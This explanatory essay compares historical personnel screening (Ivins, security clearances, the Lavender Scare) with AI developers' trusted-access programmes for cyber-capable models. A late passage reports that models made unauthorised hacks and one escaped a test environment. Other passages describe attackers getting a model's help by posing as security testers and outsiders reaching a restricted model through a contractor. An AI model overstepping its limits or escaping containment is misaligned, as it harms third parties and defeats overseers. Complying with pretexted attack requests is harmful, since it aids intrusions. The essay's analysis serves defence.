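The panel already knew the outcome when it read the file, which makes warning signs much easier to see. If 1 in 20 of the 8,902 people approved in 2024 had at some time had a serious mental illness, that would be about 445 people. Excluding all of them to stop one person like Ivins would bar 444 harmless scientists from their work and discourage others from seeing a psychiatrist. But a stated plan to poison someone is much rarer than a diagnosis, and a screen based only on evidence like that would exclude very few people.

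Some people also doubt that Ivins was guilty. No court tried him, and several members of Congress, including one of the senators the letters were addressed to, did not believe he had acted alone. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence by itself could not settle where the anthrax came from. The review did not assess the psychological evidence. An article in *The Hospitalist* objected to the behavioural panel itself, arguing that experts who consult for law enforcement risk bias when they form an opinion about a suspect, and that readers might infer Ivins's guilt from his unpleasant habits.

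If Ivins was innocent, a stricter screen would have removed a troubled but harmless man and left whoever sent the letters with access, and the attacks would have happened anyway. The panel found the Justice Department's case persuasive, and it seems too strong to dismiss, but a policy for thousands of scientists shouldn't depend on it alone.

### The dispute over personality screening

The Ivins case led many people to ask why civilian laboratories had nothing like the nuclear programme. Two expert bodies considered the idea in 2009 and advised against it.

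The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a formal national reliability programme for scientists who work with select agents. It saw little evidence that such programmes catch dangerous insiders, and it expected them to burden laboratories and drive good researchers out of the field. That would leave fewer people working on vaccines and treatments, which also defend against biological attack. The board preferred to strengthen the existing checks and make laboratory staff more willing to raise concerns about colleagues.

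The National Research Council reached a similar view in *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*. It found no good evidence that psychological tests could identify a future terrorist, and recommended that laboratories build a culture of trust and responsibility in which managers know their staff and notice when someone is in trouble. It also recommended keeping the FBI's records check, but letting people who fail it explain the circumstances on appeal instead of only correcting factual errors.

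Supporters of tighter screening replied that a single insider could do enormous harm, and that Ivins had worked among colleagues who liked him. A laboratory's culture depends on people noticing and reporting problems, but his colleagues had noticed some odd behaviour and done very little. Asking staff to disclose their own problems fails because those with the most to hide can leave them out.

The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) says that the panel did not try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and that none of its members believed one exists. The bodies that reported in 2009 rejected a general personality test, while the panel wanted officials to read an individual's records and follow up on what they found. The evidence supports both positions. There are hardly any bioterrorists, and no questionnaire has ever been validated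 on them, but officials don't need a theory of personality to see that a plan to poison someone is alarming.

As a compromise, the government requires laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, known as Tier 1 agents, to run their own suitability assessment programme in addition to the FBI's check. *FAQ Security Risk Assessments*, a guidance page, describes this requirement, which applied to 119 of the 230 registered institutions in 2024. Local managers can learn things that no database contains, but they also have research to finish and may be reluctant to lose a valued colleague, as the Army perhaps was with its anthrax expert.

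### State secrets

Security clearances involve far more people than either of the other programmes. More than four million Americans were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. An applicant fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and an official weighs the results against written guidelines. Anyone who passes must sign a legally binding secrecy agreement, and should then see only the information their job requires. Most agencies refuse well under a tenth of applicants, and in the past they refused some on political or sexual grounds that had little to do with spying.

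The best public record of screening failures comes from the US defence personnel research centre, which has tracked known spies for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. A few never faced trial, for instance because they defected or died first.

Of the 209, 138 held a clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The 138 were either false negatives or people who changed after passing the screen. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had current access. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, never held a clearance, but she transcribed the notes her husband brought home from the State Department and passed papers to Cuban agents. Screening reveals much less about an applicant's spouse or friends than about the applicant.

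Known cases of spying by people with clearances are very rare. Of the known spies who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held clearances, or about 1.4 a year. If around three million people held clearances at any given time, roughly 1 in 2 million of them began spying each year and were later caught.

#### Before or after the clearance

An entrance screen cannot catch an intention that someone forms later, so its usefulness against spies depends heavily on how many of them planned to betray their country from the start.

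Some spies clearly planned their espionage in advance. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes through a fellow student and trained her in Cuba in 1985, including with practice polygraph tests. She passed secrets to Havana for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba. Kendall Myers followed Cuba's instructions to find a job with classified access, then rose from a Secret to a Top Secret clearance. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered his services to the East Germans and the Soviets while officials were still processing his clearance, and was caught in a sting before he had any secrets to sell.

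Others turned much later. Jim Nicholson had worked for the CIA for more than a decade when he began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. He blamed an expensive divorce. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, was 59 when he fell in love with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student and began answering her questions about American war plans. Ariel Weinmann joined the Navy in 2003 looking for adventure and honour. Two years later his fiancée returned his ring, and he deserted with a stolen laptop full of classified files.

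Security specialists generally believe that most spies were loyal when they got their clearance. Herbig's figures loosely fit this view. Among those who began spying after 1990, half were at least 40 years old when they started, and only 16 percent were under 30. But age is weak evidence, because 43 percent of that group held no clearance and people can apply for their first one in middle age. Herbig's tables classify spies by the clearance they held when they started, not by when they decided to spy. To determine who was loyal when cleared, a researcher would have to reconstruct each person's state of mind, often from a confession made as part of a plea bargain. A spy who had planned everything from the start might lie and blame a later event, such as a divorce.

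If most spies do turn late, that strengthens the case for spending more on later checks than on a better entrance test.

#### Whether spies now have shorter careers

Herbig reports that 37 percent of spies who started before 1980 spied for at least five years, compared with 26 percent of those who started in the 1980s and 18 percent of those who started later. She calls this decline heartening for counterespionage.

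Spying careers may not have shortened as much as they appear to have. A study that ended in 2015 could include someone who started spying in 2005 and was caught six months later, but not someone who started the same year and will be caught in 2030. The most recent group is therefore missing some of its longest careers. Marta Velazquez, the student who recruited Montes, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public learned of it only in 2013, so she was absent from the research centre's previous report, published in 2008.

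### Jack Teixeira

The best-known recent failure is the case of Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Neither a foreign government nor money was involved. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty the following year and received a 15-year sentence.

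Prosecutors said that his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make racial threats. The local police refused him a firearms licence because of it. When he applied again, he cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to trust him with a gun, and he got the licence. The police had treated the government's approval as evidence of good character, although the two institutions were assessing different things.

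His unit had several chances to stop him. According to the Air Force's investigation, colleagues had seen him reading intelligence he had no need for, and supervisors had told him to stop, but some of those who knew chose not to report everything to security officials. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. As with Ivins, people close to him had useful information that did not reach anyone who would act on it.

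Teixeira seems to have wanted to impress his friends. Screening for debt, foreign contacts or hatred of the government would not easily reveal that motive. It is also common among decent young people, so refusing everyone who likes to show off would leave many jobs unfilled. The Air Force could more easily have limited what a computer technician could read.

### Continuous vetting

Until recently, investigators reinvestigated people with a Top Secret clearance about every five years and people with a Secret clearance about every ten. If an arrest or bankruptcy is equally likely at any point between two investigations, one that nobody reported would go unnoticed for an average of two and a half years for Top Secret holders and five years for Secret holders.

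Continuous vetting replaces these periodic reviews with automatic checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records. A new arrest can produce an alert within days, and an official then decides whether it matters. The Defense Department had enrolled its cleared workforce in an early version by the end of 2021, and the government has since begun to extend the checks to employees in positions of public trust who don't handle secrets. The computer system meant to support the checks is years behind schedule.

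Faster checks are a clear improvement for trouble that leaves a record. Teixeira was presumably enrolled throughout his leaks, but showing documents to friends in a private chat group leaves no trace in a court or credit database. Bishop's affair would not have left one either. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, so he disclosed his lover but changed her name to a man's.

The checks also detect some motives better than others. Herbig found that money was a motive for 45 percent of those who started spying in the 1980s but 28 percent of those who started after 1990, and 68 percent of the later group received no payment. Monitoring bank records and debts may catch someone who spies for money, but the government would have learned very little from it about Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who spied for Cuba for 30 years out of admiration for Fidel Castro and took no money.

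### What the records leave out

Judging any of these screens requires knowing how many would-be misusers it stopped and how many it let in, and neither number can be found in the records. Suppose a pathogen programme approves 4,210 applications, refuses 18 people and sees no attacks that year. Ten of the 18 might have gone on to steal anthrax, which would make the screen very effective, or all 18 might have been harmless, in which case it only ended their research. Five of the people approved might also be planning to poison someone later. The annual report would look the same in each case, because refused applicants never get the access that would show whether they would misuse it.

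People whom the screen deters are even harder to count, since they never apply. The share of spies without a clearance rose from 18 percent before 1980 to 43 percent after 1990. The clearance process may have deterred or caught more dangerous applicants, but prosecutors may also now charge more kinds of conduct as espionage, such as illegal exports of military technology. Herbig mentions this change in prosecutions as part of the explanation.

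The records also leave out undetected insiders, and Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly some. As in studies of psychopathy among prisoners, the missing people are probably the most careful.

A long period without an attack is only weak evidence that attacks are very rare. The Federal Select Agent Program states that work in its registered laboratories has caused no reported illness or death among the general public since 2003. If approved insiders carried out attacks at random about once every seven years, the chance of seeing none in 22 years would still be 5 percent. The record therefore makes a much higher rate unlikely, but it is too short to show whether the rate is one attack in ten years or one in a thousand, a difference that matters greatly for a pathogen that could kill millions.

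Agencies can learn a little more by creating opportunities themselves. Undercover FBI agents caught several of the people in Herbig's study by posing as foreign buyers. Robert Hoffman, who had just retired after 20 years in the Navy, agreed within hours to help a fictitious Russian, and left secrets about tracking submarines for him to collect. But the FBI tests people it already suspects, so its results don't show how many unsuspected employees would do the same. An agency could estimate this by making false offers to a random sample of its cleared staff. Even if all 3,000 people in a sample refused, the agency could conclude only that the share who would accept was probably below 1 in 1,000. Among four million cleared people, that could still mean as many as 4,000.

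## How AI developers decide who gets restricted capabilities

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a programme to decide who may use their strongest models for hacking, which security professionals do with the system owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The programmes use the information an AI developer has about a customer, which is mostly an application form and, later, a record of what the customer asked the model to do. Investigators checking someone for a security clearance can also talk to the person's former neighbours.

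Both companies try to find out who is asking, because a developer can't decide whether to answer from the request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. A hospital's engineer would ask this to fix them, but a thief who had copied the hospital's code could send the same words. Refusing all such requests would leave the hospital exposed, and answering them all would help the thief.

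AI developers normally train their models to refuse some dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block those that look harmful. Trusted access relaxes one or both of these barriers for approved users.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Its models refused fewer requests from individuals who passed an automated identity check, and the company invited a few organisations to use more permissive models. On 14 April OpenAI added more tiers and said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer requests.

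In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to decide who gets access using "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification, and to automate the decision over time. It didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic was far more restrictive. The same month, it gave its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

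OpenAI's position has some merit, since fixed rules are harder to bend for friends and important customers. But someone still has to decide whether a person with a particular name and job should have a hacking model, and OpenAI has since become more selective about this.

OpenAI has also tightened its account rules. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on login protection that resists phishing (tricking people into handing over their login details), according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In August the company reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) added that from 1 September every individual account in the programme would need a hardware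 security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps to log in. The key prevents a thief from getting into an approved account with a stolen password alone, but it doesn't stop an approved user with bad intentions, who can buy one too.

As of December 2026, what a customer can do depends on both the tier and the model. OpenAI lists more models than the table shows, and they follow the same pattern.

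| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
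| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

The rules for GPT-6 Astra are narrower because of what the model can do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its release in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a researcher who works alone normally can't get Astra's restricted cyber functions, however good their record.

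The largest change since October came on 5 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework, and released it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks, but at the end of November those customers still needed separate approval for this model. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI also checks whether the model's actions match what the user is authorised to do.

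That last check seems more useful than anything on the application form. A penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's systems) may have permission to attack one company but not another, so their general trustworthiness matters less than whether they have permission to attack the current target.

Some customers don't apply through the ordinary form. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. Developers don't need registration numbers to confirm that these organisations exist, so the remaining risk comes mostly from insiders, who also caused many of the failures in older government programmes.

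### Choosing projects in biology

OpenAI selects people differently for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research. The company's Rosalind Biodefense programme offers the model free to developers building defences against epidemics, such as early-warning systems or tools for developing vaccines. Applicants explain how their work would make society more resilient and what support they need, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

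One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI separately gave access to selected public health and biodefence bodies of the US government and its allies. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works on vaccines against epidemic threats.

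As described, OpenAI's process resembles a grant competition more than a security check. OpenAI is looking for valuable projects, but a project's value isn't evidence that everyone on the team is safe. For instance, a company that screens DNA orders has to know what a dangerous order looks like, and that knowledge would also be useful to someone who wanted to poison people.

Still, with so few projects, OpenAI can look closely at each team and reject any that worries it, as the enhancement laboratory could. This would be much harder in a programme with thousands of members.

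### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started by giving access to a small group of organisations and has gradually added more. In April, about 40 received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure the world's most important software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic explained that it couldn't release such a model widely because, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Meanwhile, a separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use its less dangerous models with fewer blocks.

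On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two into a single programme with three tiers. The table shows Anthropic's rules as of December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
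| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

Everyone verifies their identity, and higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an organisation describes its security work and attests that its accounts have basic protections. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs outside evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published software flaw. A smaller firm without this kind of evidence can qualify if it registered as a business at least a year ago, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house testing team has to document both itself and its company's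 security programme.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth together with the US government. Applicants have to show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself, because most people who defend one don't need to attack it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that existing members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new approval for the models they already used. Some organisations with the fewest restrictions therefore got access before the current rules existed.

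None of these requirements directly tests character. The closest is that organisations applying for the upper two tiers must attest that they carry out background checks. Anthropic takes the organisation's word for this, and the organisation chooses who gets access. If 1,000 organisations each filled 75 places, 75,000 people could use the model for offensive work, and Anthropic would have vetted their employers but not the people themselves. If 1 in 10,000 of them wanted to misuse the model, that would be seven or eight people.

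In Anthropic's upper tiers, an approved organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. In October the company said that it also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or legally compel an organisation to give up its access, and that it is more careful with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This is sensible, because even an honest firm may have to obey a dishonest government. A refusal may therefore have little to do with the applicant's own conduct. Such rules can shut out good researchers, and Anthropic expects to decline some eligible applicants by mistake.

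Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days. That is fair to someone who forgot a certificate, but it also gives an impostor more chances. If each application had an independent 10 percent chance of deceiving the reviewers, an impostor who applied ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The chances presumably aren't independent, since reviewers can look at earlier attempts, but reapplying could help an impostor much more if they don't.

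Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have permission to use certain Claude models without data retention are exempt. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the records on cloud systems they control. Businesses have good reason to want this, because a record of their unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to a thief. But monitoring is the part of the scheme that can catch someone who passed every check, and Anthropic has the least data to monitor from the exempt organisations.

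The programme has changed little since October. Anthropic has added a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and begun accepting applications from companies that want to build limited defensive products on its models for their own customers. Those customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. From 15 December, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant logins.

### What the test of the tiers measured

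Before expanding the programme, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times under each tier's safeguards, for a total of 50 trials per tier.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
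| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6 percent of the time without safeguards. With Red Team Access, it succeeded 34 times out of 50, or 68 percent, so the safeguards at that tier hardly hindered it on these challenges.

OpenAI ran a comparable test with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them for users without approval and 2.0 percent for users with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. In both companies' programmes, the large increase comes between the defensive tier and the offensive one, so an impostor who gets into a lower tier gains relatively little help with a complicated attack.

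The test result is only partly reassuring. Four successes in 50 is 8 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent. An attacker can also try more than once, though a long series of blocked attempts should attract attention. The test also doesn't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate defensive work, which Anthropic admits still happens.

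More importantly, Anthropic tested what each tier permits but not whether the vetting lets the right people into each tier. The risk from impostors depends on both. Suppose 100 impostors apply for Defense Access and 30 get in, while another 100 apply for Red Team Access and 5 get in. If each admitted impostor tries one complicated attack, the 30 will complete about 2.4 attacks (30 × 8 percent) and the 5 will complete about 3.4 (5 × 68 percent). Anthropic measured the success rates, but the admission numbers are invented, and changing either one could reverse the comparison.

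A developer could estimate those numbers by hiring people to submit false applications. In a similar test in 2007, investigators from the GAO, the US government's auditor, set up a sham company and obtained a genuine licence for radioactive materials from the nuclear regulator within 28 days. If 100 varied and well-prepared false applications all failed, the developer could conclude that applications of that quality probably pass less than 3 percent of the time. The developer would still learn little about real security testers who become dishonest after joining, because their applications would have been true.

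### The proposals behind the programmes

Researchers have proposed several schemes of this kind. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), written by Ee and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes "differential access", in which developers give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers by controlling who gets which capabilities. Developers should actively promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and refuse access to the most dangerous by default. Ee and colleagues still want some defenders to have access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that they can prepare before attackers get similar ones.

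The tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this scheme fairly well. Anyone may use the ordinary models to review their own code, verified defenders get more access, and a small group gets the tools most useful for attacks. The reasoning requires only that defenders gain more than attackers do, which could be true even if the developer mistakenly approves a few attackers.

Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative applies similar reasoning to biological tools, matching the group of users and the form of access to the danger of the tool. Biological tools leave less room for error than hacking tools, because deaths in an epidemic can't be undone the way a bank can restore its data from a backup.

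*Know Your Scientist*, by Feldman and colleagues, has three tiers of a different sort. OpenAI and Anthropic use tiers to give some customers more than others, whereas here every user goes through all three:

1. The researcher's institution vets and vouches for them.
2. Software compares the proteins that the researcher designs with known dangerous ones and estimates what they would do.
3. The provider watches the researcher's activity over time for patterns that don't fit the declared project.

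Only the first tier involves a judgement about the person, and the provider leaves that to the institution. The second tier would flag a dangerous design regardless of who submitted it. This is an advantage, because a protein is much easier to examine than a person's character. However, this tier could miss a new design that is dangerous but doesn't resemble anything on record.

All these proposals and programmes rely on some mix of identity, affiliation, stated purpose and monitoring. None includes a personality questionnaire, a lie detector or a test of how applicants behave when they think nobody is watching.

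Developers can reasonably leave these tests out, because the tests would flag far more harmless people than people who would misuse the capabilities, and applicants could fake good results on many of them.

The word "trusted" can still mislead people, as Jack Teixeira's government job misled the police who gave him a firearms licence. An employer could likewise take Daybreak Red approval as evidence that a tester is trustworthy, when OpenAI has established only that the tester works for a real company with a plausible need.

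### How the wrong people have got in

Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen carefully chosen organisations, but in April 2026 outsiders reached the model through a contractor's access. The selection process didn't stop them because they had never applied.

This kind of failure becomes more likely as a programme grows. If each approved organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, for example through a careless contractor, a programme with 40 organisations has a 33 percent chance of at least one such failure in a year. With 1,000 organisations, a failure is almost certain. Even if the chance for each organisation fell to 0.1 percent, the larger programme would still have a 63 percent chance. Hardware keys, approved networks and limits on the number of users all reduce the chance for each organisation. For a widely shared model, these account controls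 may prevent more misuse than any improvement in judging applicants.

In the other well-known case, which Anthropic described in November 2025, a group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Its members got Claude's help by posing as legitimate security testers.

This case mainly shows what happens without screening, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that screening fails. The attackers told their story to the model, which could not check it. Under current rules, Anthropic would ask anyone wanting that kind of help for proof of a real testing business, which a lone criminal would find difficult to provide.

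A government could probably pass the check. It could register a company, employ certified testers, have them do honest work for a year, and then apply with authentic documents. Anthropic's questions about an organisation's legal environment and ultimate customers may help catch some of these cases, but the check remains weakest against the applicants with the most money and patience.

Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 through monitoring. It noticed suspicious activity, investigated and banned the accounts. By then the group had attacked its targets, so monitoring limited the damage without preventing it. A developer with no record of the conversations would have been even less likely to notice the activity.

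However carefully developers vet users, the model itself may go further than a user wants. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI's models carried out several unauthorised hacks during the summer of 2026, and in one case escaped a test environment and broke into a large online repository. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber behaves much better. According to company figures reported by International Business Times Australia, it went out of bounds in 0.07 percent of graded runs when tested without the safety instructions used in deployment, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Even at the lower rate, 10,000 runs a day would produce about seven violations, possibly all on behalf of trustworthy users.

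### Models that anyone can download

Access screening doesn't cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can copy the files, remove the safeguards and use the model on their own computers. The developer can't see what they do with it or make them stop.

By recent estimates, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. That is the gap in general ability, and the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. But if four months is roughly right for hacking too, screening a closed model's users can keep a determined attacker from getting equally good help for only a few months. When OpenAI launched its programme in February, it predicted that many developers would soon offer models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones.

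The value of a few months' head start depends on what defenders do with it. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 1,000 a day. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true number is much higher, because the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. That is an impressive use of a head start, but the flaws still have to be fixed. If a software company writes a patch in a week and a hospital takes six months to install it, attackers with an open model will have about two months to exploit the flaw there.

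A delay helps less against biological threats. CEPI aims to develop vaccines against new epidemic threats within 100 days, which would take up most of a four-month lead, and the work can't begin until scientists know which pathogen they are facing. Laboratories can still use the delay to build warning systems and treatments that work against many pathogens, but they can't protect people in advance against everything a model might help someone design.

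Open models also weaken the case for keeping defenders out. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. They have a point, because refusing a defender does more harm as attackers get better tools. Admitting a misuser also does less harm as open models improve, since that person could have obtained more of the same capabilities elsewhere.

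Developers should therefore loosen each restriction as open models catch up and keep the strictest rules for the newest capabilities. OpenAI's tiers already work roughly this way, since Blue unlocks GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra. Anthropic has also widened access, from 40 organisations in April to a programme open to individual researchers in October. Neither company has published a rule that ties access to what people can download elsewhere. Such a rule would make their decisions easier to check.

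### Friction, accountability and revocation

Supporters of trusted access can accept most of these criticisms. They claim that screening may make misuse slower, riskier and easier to stop even if it can't detect bad character.

Anthropic's rules for small testing firms would slow impostors down. An impostor without a real firm would have to found or acquire one, wait until its registration was a year old, and produce two certified testers and some evidence of work for clients. Many criminals would give up or use something else. Those who give up are likely to be impulsive or poorly funded, so the patient deceivers remain, as they do in staged trials.

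Restrictions also burden honest users, especially those with the least time and money. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The subsidy helps a small water company that can't afford the model, but if the company has no security staff to write the application, it will also need the support.

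Developers hold approved testers accountable by keeping records. If a tester attacks a stranger's network, the developer has their verified name, their employer and a log of their requests. These records do little to deter a member of a foreign intelligence service, and they could lead investigators to the wrong person if someone has stolen the tester's account, which is another reason to require hardware keys.

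The clearest advantage of these programmes over an open release is that developers can withdraw access. Anthropic can narrow or end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

But revoking access doesn't undo what the person has already done with it. If a model has written a working program for breaking into a bank, the program will still work after the developer closes the account. A model can also do in an afternoon what used to take a team weeks, so a misuser may need access only briefly, and human reviewers who look at suspicious conversations the next morning could be too late.

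This is why it matters so much that some blocks stop an action before it happens, even when the user is approved. Under Red Team Access, Anthropic's classifiers still interrupt any customer's attempts to deploy ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) or to test high-risk safety systems. The same block stops an impostor, a thief using an honest tester's account, and an employee who has just decided to steal.

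## Wrongful exclusion and political misuse of screens

AI developers mostly check narrow facts, such as whether an applicant works for a real company. Governments have often screened for much vaguer qualities, such as loyalty or sound character, which gives officials wide discretion over what counts. During the Cold War, officials in the United States and the Soviet Union used such screens against people who hadn't betrayed anyone.

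### Gay employees as security risks

Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) required federal employees to be "reliable, trustworthy, of good conduct and character" and completely loyal to the United States. Its list of warning signs included "sexual perversion", which officials took to mean homosexuality. Much of the rest of the order would look reasonable in a modern access programme. It required closer investigation of people whose jobs would let them do more damage, and it counted lying to the government or being open to coercion against an employee.

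The head of each agency decided whom to dismiss. Employees had almost nowhere to appeal, because the order stopped the existing Loyalty Review Board from taking new cases. It also barred dismissed employees from other federal jobs unless officials made a special finding in their favour.

The policy drew on a 1950 Senate investigation, which *These People Are Frightened to Death* (Adkins, 2016) describes from the committee's records. The committee concluded that gay people were vulnerable to blackmail, emotionally unstable and morally weak, though it had little evidence that foreign agents had blackmailed any of them and heard from no gay witnesses. One senator asked the Surgeon General whether there was a quick test for homosexuality, like an X-ray, and he told her there wasn't.

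The psychiatrist George Raines told the senators that he had known a thousand well-adjusted gay men and lesbians. He warned that psychiatrists got a distorted picture because "only sick people go to a doctor". Studying psychopathy only in prisons creates the same problem. Two years later, American psychiatry's first diagnostic manual, overseen by a committee that Raines chaired, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". A conscientious official who consulted the best psychiatric authority of 1953 would therefore have found support for the ban.

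Real spies were rare, which probably made matters worse. According to the National Park Service's *Executive Order 10450*, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies found few Communists in the State Department and turned to gay employees instead. Adkins notes that investigators kept uncovering gay people, which encouraged them to continue. When a screen almost never finds a traitor, its operators have little to report, so they may be tempted to look for something more common and count each discovery as a success.

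Historians' estimates of how many gay employees lost their jobs range from 5,000 to tens of thousands. The National Park Service estimates that 7,000 to 10,000 resigned or were dismissed. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, was among those who resigned. The New York Times had written that perhaps only the president knew more of the country's strategic secrets than he did.

The Army Map Service dismissed the astronomer Franklin Kameny in 1957 over a 1956 arrest for consensual contact with another man. He appealed as far as the Supreme Court and lost in 1961. The Civil Service Commission dropped its ban on gay employees in 1975, but restrictions on security clearances lasted longer. According to NSA's *The Lavender Scare*, a 1995 order ended the intelligence agencies' exclusion of people solely for their sexual orientation.

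The ban also strengthened the blackmail threat that supposedly justified it. A foreign agent could threaten to expose a gay official because exposure would end the official's career. The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, later concluded that gay people were no greater security risk than anyone else, provided that they could disclose their sexuality safely. *Gay people and government security clearances* (Herek, 1990), a review of the research, found that gay people were also no more likely than others to be psychologically unstable. The government could have removed most of the blackmail risk by promising not to fire anyone for being gay.

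### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. He had Communist friends and relatives, and in 1943 he lied to security officers about an attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviet Union. The lie was a legitimate reason for concern, but the Commission knew about it when it confirmed his security clearance in 1947. By the time the Commission suspended the clearance in December 1953, he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

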